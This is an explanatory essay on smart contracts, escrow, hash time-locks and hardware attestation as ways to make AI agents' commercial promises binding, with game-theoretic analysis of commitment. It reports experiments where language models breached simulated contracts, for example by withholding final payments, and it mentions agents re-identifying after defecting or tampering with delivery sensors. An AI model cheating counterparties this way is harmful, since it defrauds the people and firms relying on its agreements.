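# Smart contracts, escrow and hardware attestation as machine-enforced commitments for AI agents

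## Why agents need binding commitments, and the machines that might supply them

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. It acts for a principal, which can be a person, a firm or another agent. Firms have begun to let agents buy, sell and negotiate for them, and the other party is increasingly an agent too. Machine-enforced commitments are technical arrangements that hold an agent to its promises without waiting for a court. Some are programs that hold money. Others rely on processors that certify what code they run, or on mathematical proofs that a computation was correct.

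Suppose a firm's agent wants to buy staff lunches from a caterer's agent. The lunches are worth $1,000 to the firm and cost the caterer $600 to make, so at a price of $800 each side gains $200. But one side has to go first. If the caterer delivers first, the firm's agent does best by keeping the $800, and if the firm pays first, the caterer's agent does best by never cooking. Each agent can work this out about the other, so neither goes first and they miss out on the $400 joint gain.

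Current models do cheat this way when their instructions don't forbid it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models carry out catering contracts in a simulation called ContractSim, with payments and deliveries alternating over eleven weeks. The models were told only to maximise their own utility. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played the customer against a supplier programmed to keep to the contract as long as the customer did. It breached in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, breached in about 42% of games as the supplier. In one game it stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients.

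Instructions against defecting, or a reminder that the parties would meet again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the customer's principal writes the customer's instructions and profits from a breach, so a caterer who cannot see those instructions has little reason to assume that they discourage one.

### What makes a promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described commitment as a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice, which works only if the other side can see it. He considered a promise necessary whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser cannot break it or would lose more than they gained by doing so. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to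 Game Theory* (2005) likewise states that a commitment has force if it is irreversible or can be undone only at a heavy loss, and that one that can be reversed with little loss wins few concessions.

A commitment can work by prevention, which makes breach impossible, or by penalty, which makes it expensive. One of Schelling's examples of prevention is the time lock on a bank vault. The clerk facing a robber cannot open the door, so has nothing to concede. His example of penalty is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, and the seller can see that this is more than the house is worth to him.

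Preventing a breach requires control over the act itself, but it doesn't require knowing how tempting the breach is. A penalty leaves the promisor able to breach, so it works only if someone detects the breach and the promisor owns enough for the loss to exceed the gain from breaching.

Schelling also noticed that the seller can undo the buyer's commitment by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A machine is attractive as the third party partly because there may be nobody to pay off, although that depends on who can alter or override it.

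Parties can sometimes manage without an enforcer by splitting the deal into small steps. Schelling imagines two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other gives too. If they give in small alternating instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. But the customers in ContractSim were already paying in instalments, and those that breached typically did so at the last one, when no further delivery was at stake. The prospect of later deals could deter this, but only if the caterer would recognise a returning customer that had cheated.

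### Why courts reach agents poorly

Human firms mostly rely on the law to make their commitments binding. Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

An AI agent has no such right, because it has no legal status of its own (Xu, 2026, *The Agent Economy*). Nobody can shame it, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way. The worst consequence it faces is termination, and even that is a weak threat, because a principal who loses one copy can start another. Developers also often create an agent for one task and discard it afterwards, which, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) observes, makes sanctions on the agent itself inapplicable.

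A reputation is no easier to attach to an agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, note that where nobody issues identities, an agent can defect and then present itself as a different agent next time. They report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

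Lawsuits can also be too slow to enforce agreements between agents, and the sums too small to sue over. A lawsuit takes months, while Xu describes agents that appear, trade and vanish within seconds, and that might pay a tenth of a cent for a single query to a model.

The cheated caterer can still sue the firm that sent the agent, which can be liable even though the agent cannot. Reid and colleagues attribute an agent's actions to the organisation that first deployed it, even if the agent copies itself without permission and keeps running. Xu, who argues for moving agent commerce onto blockchains, goes too far in calling the smart contract the only mechanism for enforcement. When two established firms in one country make a large deal through their agents, ordinary contract law can enforce it, and a machine enforcer adds mostly speed and convenience.

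The law is harder to enforce when the principal is anonymous, abroad or judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little for the threat of losing it to deter a breach. Schelling's own example is a contractor with no assets to pay damages. Training an agent to behave well does not solve this problem because, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out, it does not assure counterparties that a human will answer for an illegal act. A reliable link from each agent to a known principal would bring many of these deals back within reach of the law and so weaken the case for machine enforcement. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for credentials that provide this link are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them.

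### The enforcer that learned contracts take for granted

Computer scientists have already studied how AI agents behave when they can make promises they cannot break. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tests this with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In one of its games, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others and the apples stop growing. The paper then adds contracts. An agent can propose that the others give a cleaner some of their reward for each piece of waste it removes, and once every agent accepts, the simulation makes the transfers automatically. With such contracts and a training method adapted to them, agents in almost all of the more complex games did at least as well together as agents trained jointly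 by a single controller.

The paper acknowledges that in this setting there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". An agent can still choose not to clean, but it cannot refuse a payment it has signed for. The simulation enforces contracts from outside, with powers that few real institutions have. It can observe what every agent did, or at least an outcome that reveals who deviated. It can also collect very large sums. For the general result, the contracts must allow transfers as large as the most an agent could earn over the whole game, so no agent is ever too poor to pay. The simulation also carries out every transfer correctly and at no cost.

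*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) measured how an enforcer affects cooperation between language models, using six models that are now fairly old. Pairs of agents crossed a board, paying for each move with coloured tokens. On a quarter of the boards, neither agent could reach the goal without the other's tokens. On half, only one needed help, and on the rest, neither did. The agents could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. Without a contract, they broke 32% of those promises on average, sometimes by choice and sometimes because they had run out of tokens. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B. When the agents could sign contracts that the game software executed automatically, their joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. Here too the enforcer was part of the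 game. If a signatory could not pay, its score immediately dropped to zero.

Outside a simulation, something has to enforce the agents' commitments. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* names smart contracts and staked assets as possible ways for agents to make credible commitments. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes the Airlock, a software gate that checks a proof before allowing an agent's action and is run by a third party that both sides trust. It can hold a client's payment until the provider proves that the work is complete, then release the money without further approval from the client. In the lunch deal, this would stop either side from cheating if the two agents can find a third party they both trust and somebody can prove the food arrived.

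### The candidate machines

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers each keep a copy of and extend by shared rules, so no single computer can rewrite it. Assets such as cryptocurrencies exist as entries in the record and change hands when the record changes. Whatever the blockchain itself records and controls is called on-chain, and everything else, including the caterer's kitchen and the firm's bank account, is off-chain.

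A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to fixed rules. The computers that maintain the blockchain also run the program, so the parties to a deal don't have to trust each other to carry it out.

Escrow is money that a third party or a program holds until agreed conditions are met. The firm's agent could pay the $800 into a smart contract before the caterer buys any ingredients. The caterer's agent can see the money, and the firm can no longer spend it on something else, so escrow is a form of prevention. Escrow also creates a conditional commitment, a commitment to act in a way that depends on what others do or commit to. The money goes to the caterer if the lunches arrive and back to the firm if they do not.

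A deposit, also called collateral, a bond or a stake, consists of assets that an agent locks up and loses, wholly or partly, as a penalty if it is found in breach. The caterer might put down $300 of its own and lose it if no food comes.

An oracle is a person, sensor or other service that reports facts from outside the blockchain to a smart contract. The program holding the $800 has no access to the firm's loading bay, so it relies on an oracle to report the delivery, and it pays out even if that report is false.

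A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operator. If the firm ran its purchasing agent inside one, it could not change the agent's code halfway through a deal without being detected.

Attestation lets outsiders check which code a TEE has loaded. The hardware signs a statement with a key it holds, and the statement identifies the code by its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes whenever the code does. The caterer's agent can compare this hash with the hash of a program it has already inspected.

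A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about its private inputs. It can't confirm that a caterer delivered lunches, but it could be used if the caterer's agent were selling computing work instead. In Xu's example of such a sale, the buyer's agent places payment in a smart contract, the seller's agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has completed the task, and the contract checks the proof and pays without needing a report from an oracle. A related technique, multiparty computation (MPC), lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Two agents could use it to find out whether their price limits overlap without disclosing either limit.

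### Three tests, and a doubt about simple devices

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä surveys ways that very capable AI systems with no common authority above them might commit to one another. Agents could read each other's code or internal workings. They could jointly build a more powerful arbitrator to check whether each of them means what it promises, or pass trust along a network in which some members already understand one another. A principal could appoint a delegate whose incentives differ from its own. Repeated dealings and the threat of later punishment are another source of trust. Finally, agents could set up automatic devices that respond predictably to events, a group that seems to include smart contracts.

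Most alternatives to an automatic device require somebody to understand the agent, which is hard. Leskelä points out that after years of effort, researchers still mostly cannot explain how a worm with 302 neurons works. With an automatic device, the other side only has to understand the device.

She proposes looking for three properties in any approach to commitment: it can express a wide range of promises, it doesn't depend on one particular AI architecture, and its cost is reasonable relative to what the parties stand to gain. None of the approaches she surveys clearly has all three.

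Money locked in escrow or a deposit binds an agent in the same way whatever model runs it. The cost also seems fairly low for small deals, since Xu puts fees on the cheaper blockchain networks at fractions of a cent. However, the owner cannot use the money elsewhere while the contract holds it.

Leskelä is most sceptical about the range of contracts that simple automatic mechanisms could handle. She expects that they could not represent most of the interesting ones and would cope badly with unforeseen events. Her example is nuclear deterrence, where unusual weather has contributed to near-launches. She adds that such devices suit destructive threats better than complex trade. This may be too pessimistic for everyday commerce. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* notes that many contracts concern recurring operations such as payments and bookings, which reviewed templates can cover. In ContractSim,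 all of the agreements that the models reached fitted a fixed formal scheme of prices, delivery schedules, payment schedules and a few standard contingencies. But the models were negotiating a supply contract inside a simulation built around such terms, and they seldom included contingencies unless told to, even where contingencies could have made the contracts better.

Her other doubt is harder to answer. However transparent the device is, an intelligent agent remains outside it and can still defect by manipulating the device's surroundings. The firm's agent might, for example, leave the $800 in escrow as promised but tamper with the sensor at the loading bay.

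## What a binding contract changes in a game

If nobody could tamper with the loading bay and every contract ran exactly as written, the two agents could complete the lunch deal safely. But each could also make threats and demands that the other would have ignored before. Perfect enforcement therefore affects who gets the gains from a deal as well as whether there is one.

### A contract as a cut in the game tree

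Game theorists draw a game played in turns as a tree. Each fork belongs to one player, who chooses a branch, and each path ends in a leaf that lists what every player receives. Rational players can solve such a game backwards by working out what the last player to move would choose, then what the player before would choose knowing this, and so on back to the start. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan is the best available from every fork, including forks that play never reaches. An empty threat fails this test because the player who made it would not want to carry it out.

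Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, add smart contracts to the game tree as a new kind of move. A player could deploy infinitely many programs, but the other players only care which actions a program rules out. Deploying a contract therefore amounts to cutting branches off the tree, and a contract that cuts none is equivalent to no contract. Players may cut only their own branches, must leave themselves some way to continue, and must make the same cut at decision points they cannot tell apart.

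*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The second player can then set off a nuclear catastrophe that ruins both. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin because the second would never set off the catastrophe. But if the second player can deploy a contract before the game starts, it uses the contract to remove its own option of doing nothing when the first player keeps the coin. The first player then hands over the coin, and the catastrophe never happens.

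Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract produces the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds to it. If two players have contracts, the first contract can depend on what the second contains. This produces a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces how it will respond to each plan the follower might adopt, and can punish the follower for choosing a plan the leader doesn't want. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because the leader can always deploy a contract that does nothing.

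### Cooperation, and ten coins to divide

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Agent A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other does, each agent earns more by defecting, so both defect and get 1. If A binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, B gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. B therefore defects, and A gets nothing, less than the 1 it would have got without the contract.

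Now suppose A binds itself to cooperate if B does and to defect otherwise. B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

A contract that makes A's cooperation depend on B's needs information about what B is doing before A's move becomes final. If B moves first and the blockchain records the move, A's contract can respond to it. If they move at the same time, A's contract can check B's contract instead and cooperate only if that contract binds B to cooperate. B must also be able to read A's contract before deciding, and know that A cannot replace it. No program can work out in general what every other program will do, but Landis and Schwartzbach point out that A's contract can instead check whether B has deployed one exact piece of code.

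A cannot use its lead to get 5 here, because B can always secure 1 by defecting and will not accept 0. This result depends on Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's assumption that A commits to definite actions. If A's contract could choose at random, A could commit to cooperating slightly more than a third of the time when B cooperates. B would still cooperate, because it would average just over 1, and A would average about 4.3.

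The advantage of going first is clearer when two agents divide ten coins. A proposes a split in whole coins, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, neither gets anything. Without contracts, B accepts a single coin because one is better than none, so A offers one and keeps nine. But if B first deploys a contract that refuses any offer below nine, A's best option is to offer nine and keep one.

A can prevent this by committing before B does. A's contract offers B one coin if B is still free to accept one, and nothing otherwise. B's best choice is then to take the one coin. Whoever commits first therefore gets nine of the ten coins, and on a blockchain this can depend on who controls the order of transactions. If both agents commit to insisting on nine without seeing the other's contract, both get nothing.

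The lunch deal has the same problem. A caterer's agent that commits first to a minimum price of $990 takes $390 of the $400 gain.

### Committing to a reaction

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies commitments without a leader. Every player commits to a reaction function, which specifies an action for each combination of actions the others might take. The prisoner's dilemma has only four such functions: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, or do the opposite. These functions depend on what the other players do, not on how their programs are written, so they are less fragile than an earlier proposal by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Such a program defects against a cooperative program with slightly different code.

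If two agents copy each other, it isn't obvious what either will do. Gudmundsson and Hougaard look for fixed points, which are outcomes where each player's action is what its function prescribes given everyone else's actions. Two copiers have two fixed points, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of functions by the fixed point they like best and prefer any fixed point to none. In an equilibrium, the players agree on which fixed point is best and nobody gains by switching to another function. Two copiers are in equilibrium, because one that switched to always defecting would get 1 instead of 3.

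The result depends heavily on the assumption that players expect the best fixed point, since mutual defection is just as consistent with the two functions. In practice, whoever writes the contract that computes the outcome would have to make it select the better fixed point.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that every game of this kind with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. They do this by putting the players in an order and solving the game as if the players moved in turn. Each player's reaction then depends only on the players before it, which leaves exactly one fixed point. But an equilibrium need not treat the players equally. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In every equilibrium, one player fixes a side and the other responds and wins.

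There can also be too many equilibria. In a two-player game, any outcome is possible in equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. With four or more players, any outcome is possible in equilibrium, however bad.

To narrow this down, Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider "safe" reaction functions, which never leave a player with less than it could have guaranteed itself, whatever the others do. Copying is safe in the prisoner's dilemma. They recommend matching the others' average contribution, rounded down, in public-good games, where each contribution benefits everyone but returns less to the contributor than they put in.

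Suppose four agents have ten coins each, and every coin invested pays each of the four half a coin. If everyone invests everything, each gains 10. If the other three invest everything unconditionally, an agent that invests nothing gains 15. But suppose the other three follow a rule under which each invests the average of what the other agents invest, rounded down. Their investments start at ten coins each and fall to six, then four, two, one and finally zero, so the free-rider gains nothing. If the rule rounded up, an agent could invest nine coins while the others stayed at ten, and it would end up half a coin better off than if it had invested all ten.

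Public-good games suit smart contracts because the contributions can be on-chain. Each agent would put its maximum contribution in escrow along with its reaction function, and a shared contract would work out the fixed point, make the investments and return the rest. However, some games have no equilibrium in safe functions, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard give an example with two players and three actions.

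### Which games survive the arrival of contracts

Designers of auctions and escrows usually analyse them as if the participants had no contracts of their own. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can also deploy contracts, in any order.

No theorem establishes how many games are resilient, but there is reason to expect resilience to be rare where interests conflict. The leader needs only an outcome it prefers to the usual one and a threat severe enough to make the others accept it. A game is resilient if all the players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it, but contracts add nothing in that case. Resilience is also not always desirable. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, is not resilient because two contracts can turn mutual defection into cooperation.

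Checking for resilience is feasible in two-player games where both sides see every move. An algorithm by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach works up from the leaves of the game tree and records which outcomes the leader could force at each fork. Its running time grows with the number of forks times the number of leaves. Running it once for each order of commitment shows whether the game is resilient. With three players and hidden moves, the check is NP-hard even for a single contract, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With an unlimited number of players it is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder still. A game that resists contracts from a given number of players also resists them from fewer, so a designer can skip some of the cases.

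Landis and Schwartzbach apply the test to two published escrow schemes, and only one passes. In the scheme that fails, buyer and seller both put down deposits. The seller first publishes a hash of a digital file, and if the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the delivered file's hash with the published one. Suppose the file is worth $1,000 to the buyer and sells for $800, and each deposit is $100. The seller commits to sending the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who complies gets the file but loses the dispute and the deposit, which still leaves them $100 ahead, while refusing would only get them their money back.

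The seller earns $800 whether or not the buyer makes the false dispute, so the attack matters only if, as the proof assumes, the seller would rather see the buyer worse off. The scheme that passes uses a fallible oracle to settle disputes, so a false dispute might cost the seller the payment. The seller therefore has no reason to provoke one.

### Attacks on auctions and transaction fees

In a second paper, *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study the fees that blockchain users pay. Each block has limited space, so users bid to have their transactions included. The attack is easiest to follow with three bidders who value a place at $6, $10 and $15 and compete for two places. In an ordinary auction where they know one another's values, the top two bid just over $6 and win, which leaves them about $4 and $9 ahead.

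Now suppose the $15 bidder first deploys a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and just over $6 as usual if they don't. If they agree, the $15 bidder is certain of a place and the other two have an even chance of getting the second one. That chance is worth an average of $3 to the $6 bidder, up from nothing, and $5 to the $10 bidder, up from $4, so both comply. Every bidder gains, and the block's producer collects less than a cent instead of $12.

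The same comparison works for larger auctions. Take n bidders and m places, k of which the leader reserves for itself and its allies. Let p be the highest losing bidder's value, which is roughly the price of a place in the ordinary auction. A bidder outside the alliance who values a place at v can gain v − p in the auction, or enter a lottery with a chance of (m − k)/(n − k) of getting a nearly free place. It prefers the lottery if v/p is less than (n − k)/(n − m), which is 2 in the example. The attack therefore works only if values are not too spread out, although the leader can win over the bidders who value a place most by giving them reserved places. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that for two common distributions of values and certain levels of congestion, the attack almost always works when there are many transactions. It also works against EIP-1559, Ethereum's fee rule, where it removes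 nearly all of the tips that users can add for the producer on top of a base fee that the network destroys.

In the paper's three-bidder example, whether the attack benefits every user depends on who commits first, although the paper describes it as good for all users. Suppose the $6 bidder commits first and threatens to bid just over $10. The bidder would lose money by carrying out the threat, so the threat is believable only with a contract. The other two accept a lottery for the second place. The $15 bidder now expects to make $7.50, which is more than the $5 it would make if the threat were carried out but less than the $9 it made before anyone had contracts.

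These results assume that each bidder knows what the places are worth to the others, which is only roughly true. Deploying the contract also requires a transaction, though one long-lived contract could cover many blocks.

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) considers how much block producers can take from people who trade cryptocurrencies on decentralised exchanges. If waiting for the next block costs a trader 10% of the trade's value, the first producer can normally take no more than 10%, because the next one might charge nothing. But the first producer could take nearly everything by committing to undercut any rival that doesn't bind itself to an even higher price. The paper judges this attack infeasible at present, partly because most blockchains support too limited a set of program instructions.

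### What language models do with commitment devices

In the main experiments that give language models commitment devices, a contract takes effect only if other players agree to it. These experiments show how well models can use contracts to cooperate, but not whether a model would commit first and demand nine coins.

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with GPT-4 agents, part of the FRP-38 project backed by Flashbots, a research organisation that studies blockchain markets. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma and a public-good game ten times each, and a 20-round apple-harvesting game five times per condition. They could propose a contract requiring anyone who defected, underinvested or overharvested to pay the others. Total rewards rose by 40% in the public-good game and 33% in the harvest game, where the apples lasted 18 rounds on average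 instead of 13. The paper also reports that rewards in the prisoner's dilemma tripled from 20 to 60, which is hard to accept because two cooperating players earn only 40 between them under the payoffs it lists.

The GPT-4 agents were not especially shrewd. Flashbots notes that they several times proposed or accepted limits on harvesting and then paid penalties for breaking them. The agents did worse when Yan and colleagues let them choose more of the terms, such as who a contract covered and how long it lasted.

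*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, with more than 50,000 decisions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-good game, in every match-up. Each model was told to maximise its own points. In the contract condition, every player proposed a set of payments tied to actions, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied if all of them accepted it. In the mediation condition, players could let a third party move for them, following a published plan that depended on which other players had also delegated. This is close to A's conditional promise in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the players achieved, first with all the models equally common and then after a simulation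 in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Condition | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but that universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The theory therefore doesn't predict the large differences in the first column. Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was usually enough. In the public-good game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did.

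The gains were uneven, however, even though every contract needed consent. On a scale where 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Claude was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

Wyse and colleagues found that automatic contracts raised joint reward in a coloured-token game, but the benefit was uneven when one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Contracts raised the dependent player's reward by 68%, while the stronger player's reward did not rise significantly. A shrewd stronger player would have demanded a share of the gain, but the models often agreed to pay for an equal number of each other's moves. When they negotiated over points instead, the deals were often lopsided, and in 39% of those games the deal promised points to only one player.

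Results also depended on whether the contract was in plain language or code. In the plain-language version, the agents' negotiation served as the contract, and another language model read it to decide which moves it covered. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with this version, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a contract in code. The agents had promised each other about as much help in either form, usually slightly less than they needed. But with the plain-language contract, they made fewer of the extra trades that would have made up the difference, often explaining that the contract already covered them.

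## How a smart contract holds and releases money

In the coloured-token game, the software could take tokens from either player whenever a signed contract required it. A smart contract can only pay out money that somebody has already put under its control. It can't take money from an agent's wallet, so enforcement on a blockchain usually begins with one side locking up funds.

### One escrow from start to finish

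An account on a blockchain such as Ethereum belongs to whoever holds its private key, a secret number used to sign instructions. A signed instruction is called a transaction, and the network charges a fee for each one. A smart contract is a program with its own account. That account has no private key, so the money in it can move only according to the program's rules.

In the lunch deal, the price is $800 and delivery is due by noon on Friday. The first transaction publishes the escrow program. The firm's agent can send this transaction, but if a developer has already published a general-purpose escrow, the agent only has to add a new job to it. The job specifies the caterer's account, the price, the deadline and who will settle any dispute. The caterer's agent reads the code and the terms before agreeing.

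The firm's agent then locks the money in the escrow, probably as a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. One transaction permits the escrow to withdraw up to $800 from the firm's account, and a second triggers the withdrawal. The blockchain now lists the $800 under the escrow's account. The caterer's agent can see it there, so the caterer buys the ingredients.

On Friday the caterer delivers the food, and its agent sends a transaction claiming delivery, perhaps with the hash of a signed receipt. The escrow cannot verify the claim, so it records the time and starts a challenge period of, say, 24 hours, during which the firm's agent can send an objection. An objection freezes the money until the arbiter decides who gets it. If the firm's agent doesn't object, the caterer's agent sends a final transaction on Saturday to collect the $800. This transaction is necessary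 because a smart contract runs only when a transaction calls it. The contract then compares the time on the current block with the deadline.

If the caterer's agent never claims delivery, the firm's agent can send a refund transaction after noon on Friday and get the $800 back. The same transaction sent on Wednesday would fail. The program checks who signed the request, what stage the job has reached and what time it is. If any check fails, the $800 stays in the contract and the sender loses only the transaction fee. The same checks stop the caterer's agent from collecting before the challenge period ends. Neither side can bypass the checks unless the developer left a way to do so in the code.

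If the firm doesn't object during the 24-hour challenge period, the contract accepts the caterer's claim of delivery and releases the money. Without this rule, the firm could take the lunches and withhold payment by never confirming that they came. But the firm's agent must be running during those 24 hours, notice a false claim and pay a fee to object. A longer period gives the agent more time to do this but delays the caterer's payment.

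### Why two agents cannot simply swap

Computer scientists call an exchange fair if either both sides get what they were promised or neither gets anything. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner (1999) proved in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* that no protocol between two distrustful parties can guarantee this. Two agents trading digital goods therefore cannot guarantee a fair exchange without an escrow, even if they agree to swap the goods at the same moment.

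At the start of the exchange, neither agent has enough information to reconstruct the other's item, and by the end both do. One message must therefore be the first to give its recipient enough. Its sender doesn't yet have enough, so the recipient can stop replying and keep both items. Adding more rounds only changes which message this is. Pagnia and Gärtner's formal proof connects the problem to the older result that computers cannot be sure of reaching agreement if messages can be arbitrarily late and one computer may fail.

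The agents can reduce the problem by releasing their items a few bits at a time, so that neither is ever far ahead. But near the end, an agent with more computing power could stop sending and work out the missing bits by brute force, while the other might be unable to do the same.

A third party solves the problem by collecting both items before passing either on. A blockchain can do this for two assets recorded on it. One transaction moves both, and if either transfer fails, the network cancels the whole transaction. The computers that maintain the blockchain are the third party, so this is consistent with the theorem. The agents have to trust that enough of those computers follow the rules, but they don't have to trust any particular firm.

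A data file is harder to sell this way. Anyone can read what a public blockchain stores, so a seller who put the file in a smart contract would be making it public. The usual solution is to keep the file off-chain and sell only the key to it.

### Selling a secret

A hash time-locked payment does this with two conditions, a hash and a deadline. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string. Computing the string is easy, but finding data that produces a given string is infeasible. Suppose an agent wants to sell a dataset for $800:

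1. The seller's agent encrypts the dataset with a random secret key. It sends the buyer's agent the encrypted file and the hash of the key. The file is useless so far.
2. The buyer's agent locks $800 in a smart contract that stores the hash. The contract will pay the seller if it receives data matching the hash before Friday noon, and will return the money to the buyer after that.
3. The seller's agent sends the contract a transaction containing the key. The contract hashes the key, finds that the result matches and pays out the $800.
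4. The key is now on the blockchain, where the buyer's agent reads it and decrypts the file. Everyone else can read the key too, but they don't have the file.

If the seller's agent never reveals the key, the buyer's agent sends a refund transaction after the deadline. Once the seller's agent reveals the key, the contract should pay only the seller's account. If it paid anyone who revealed the key, as in simple descriptions, somebody watching the network could copy the key from the seller's transaction before a block includes it and claim the $800 first. The seller's agent should also send its transaction well before the deadline, because a delayed transaction could expose the key without earning anything.

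The hash guarantees that the buyer gets the key the seller chose, but not that the key opens the right dataset, or any dataset at all. The seller can add a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file meets some condition the buyer cares about, if a program can check that condition. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell used this method in 2016 to buy the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. It would be much harder to prove that a dataset is accurate.

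### Linked payments and the free option

Hash locks can also link payments on two separate blockchains, which no single transaction can cover. Suppose agents A and B want to swap A's $1,000 in stablecoins on one blockchain for B's token, also worth $1,000, on another.

A picks a secret and locks its $1,000 for B under the secret's hash, with a deadline of 48 hours. B checks this and locks its token for A under the same hash, with a deadline of 24 hours. A then reveals the secret to take the token. This makes the secret public, so B can use it to take the $1,000. If A never reveals the secret, both get their assets back when the deadlines pass. A has to lock first because it already knows the secret and could otherwise take B's token without putting up anything.

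The deadlines have to be staggered. If both were 24 hours, A could reveal the secret in the final seconds and take the token. The deadline would then pass before B's transaction reached a block, and A could reclaim its $1,000 as well. The gap between the deadlines must give B enough time to notice the secret and get a transaction recorded, even when the network is busy.

The same rule applies when a payment passes through several intermediaries. If each intermediary needs a margin of Δ and the last payment has a deadline of T, the payment before it needs a deadline of T + Δ, and the first of n payments needs one of T + (n − 1)Δ. With five payments and 24 hours for both T and Δ, an uncooperative recipient can tie up the first payer's money for five days.

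Even with the right deadlines, the swap isn't quite fair. Once B has locked its token, A has up to 24 hours to decide whether to complete the swap, while B can only wait. Suppose the token is equally likely to rise to $1,100 or fall to $900 in that time. If it rises, A reveals the secret and gains $100. If it falls, A does nothing and gets its $1,000 back. A gains $50 on average, and B loses $50 compared with not trading. Traders would call this an option and normally charge for it, but here A gets it free. B can shorten the deadlines, charge A for the option, or demand a deposit that A forfeits if it doesn't complete the swap.

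This matters more when agents trade volatile assets than when they buy goods that hold their value over a day, such as staff lunches. Agents trading volatile assets can watch prices constantly and walk away whenever that is more profitable.

### What agents use now

Most payments that people describe as agent commerce involve no escrow. They use x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A foundation whose members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google now oversees it. Hodge (2026) describes how it works in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs. A buyer's software requests something, such as data, from a web server. The server replies with a price and the code 402, which web standards have long reserved for "Payment Required". The software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A service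 called a facilitator then checks the authorisation, sends the transaction to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

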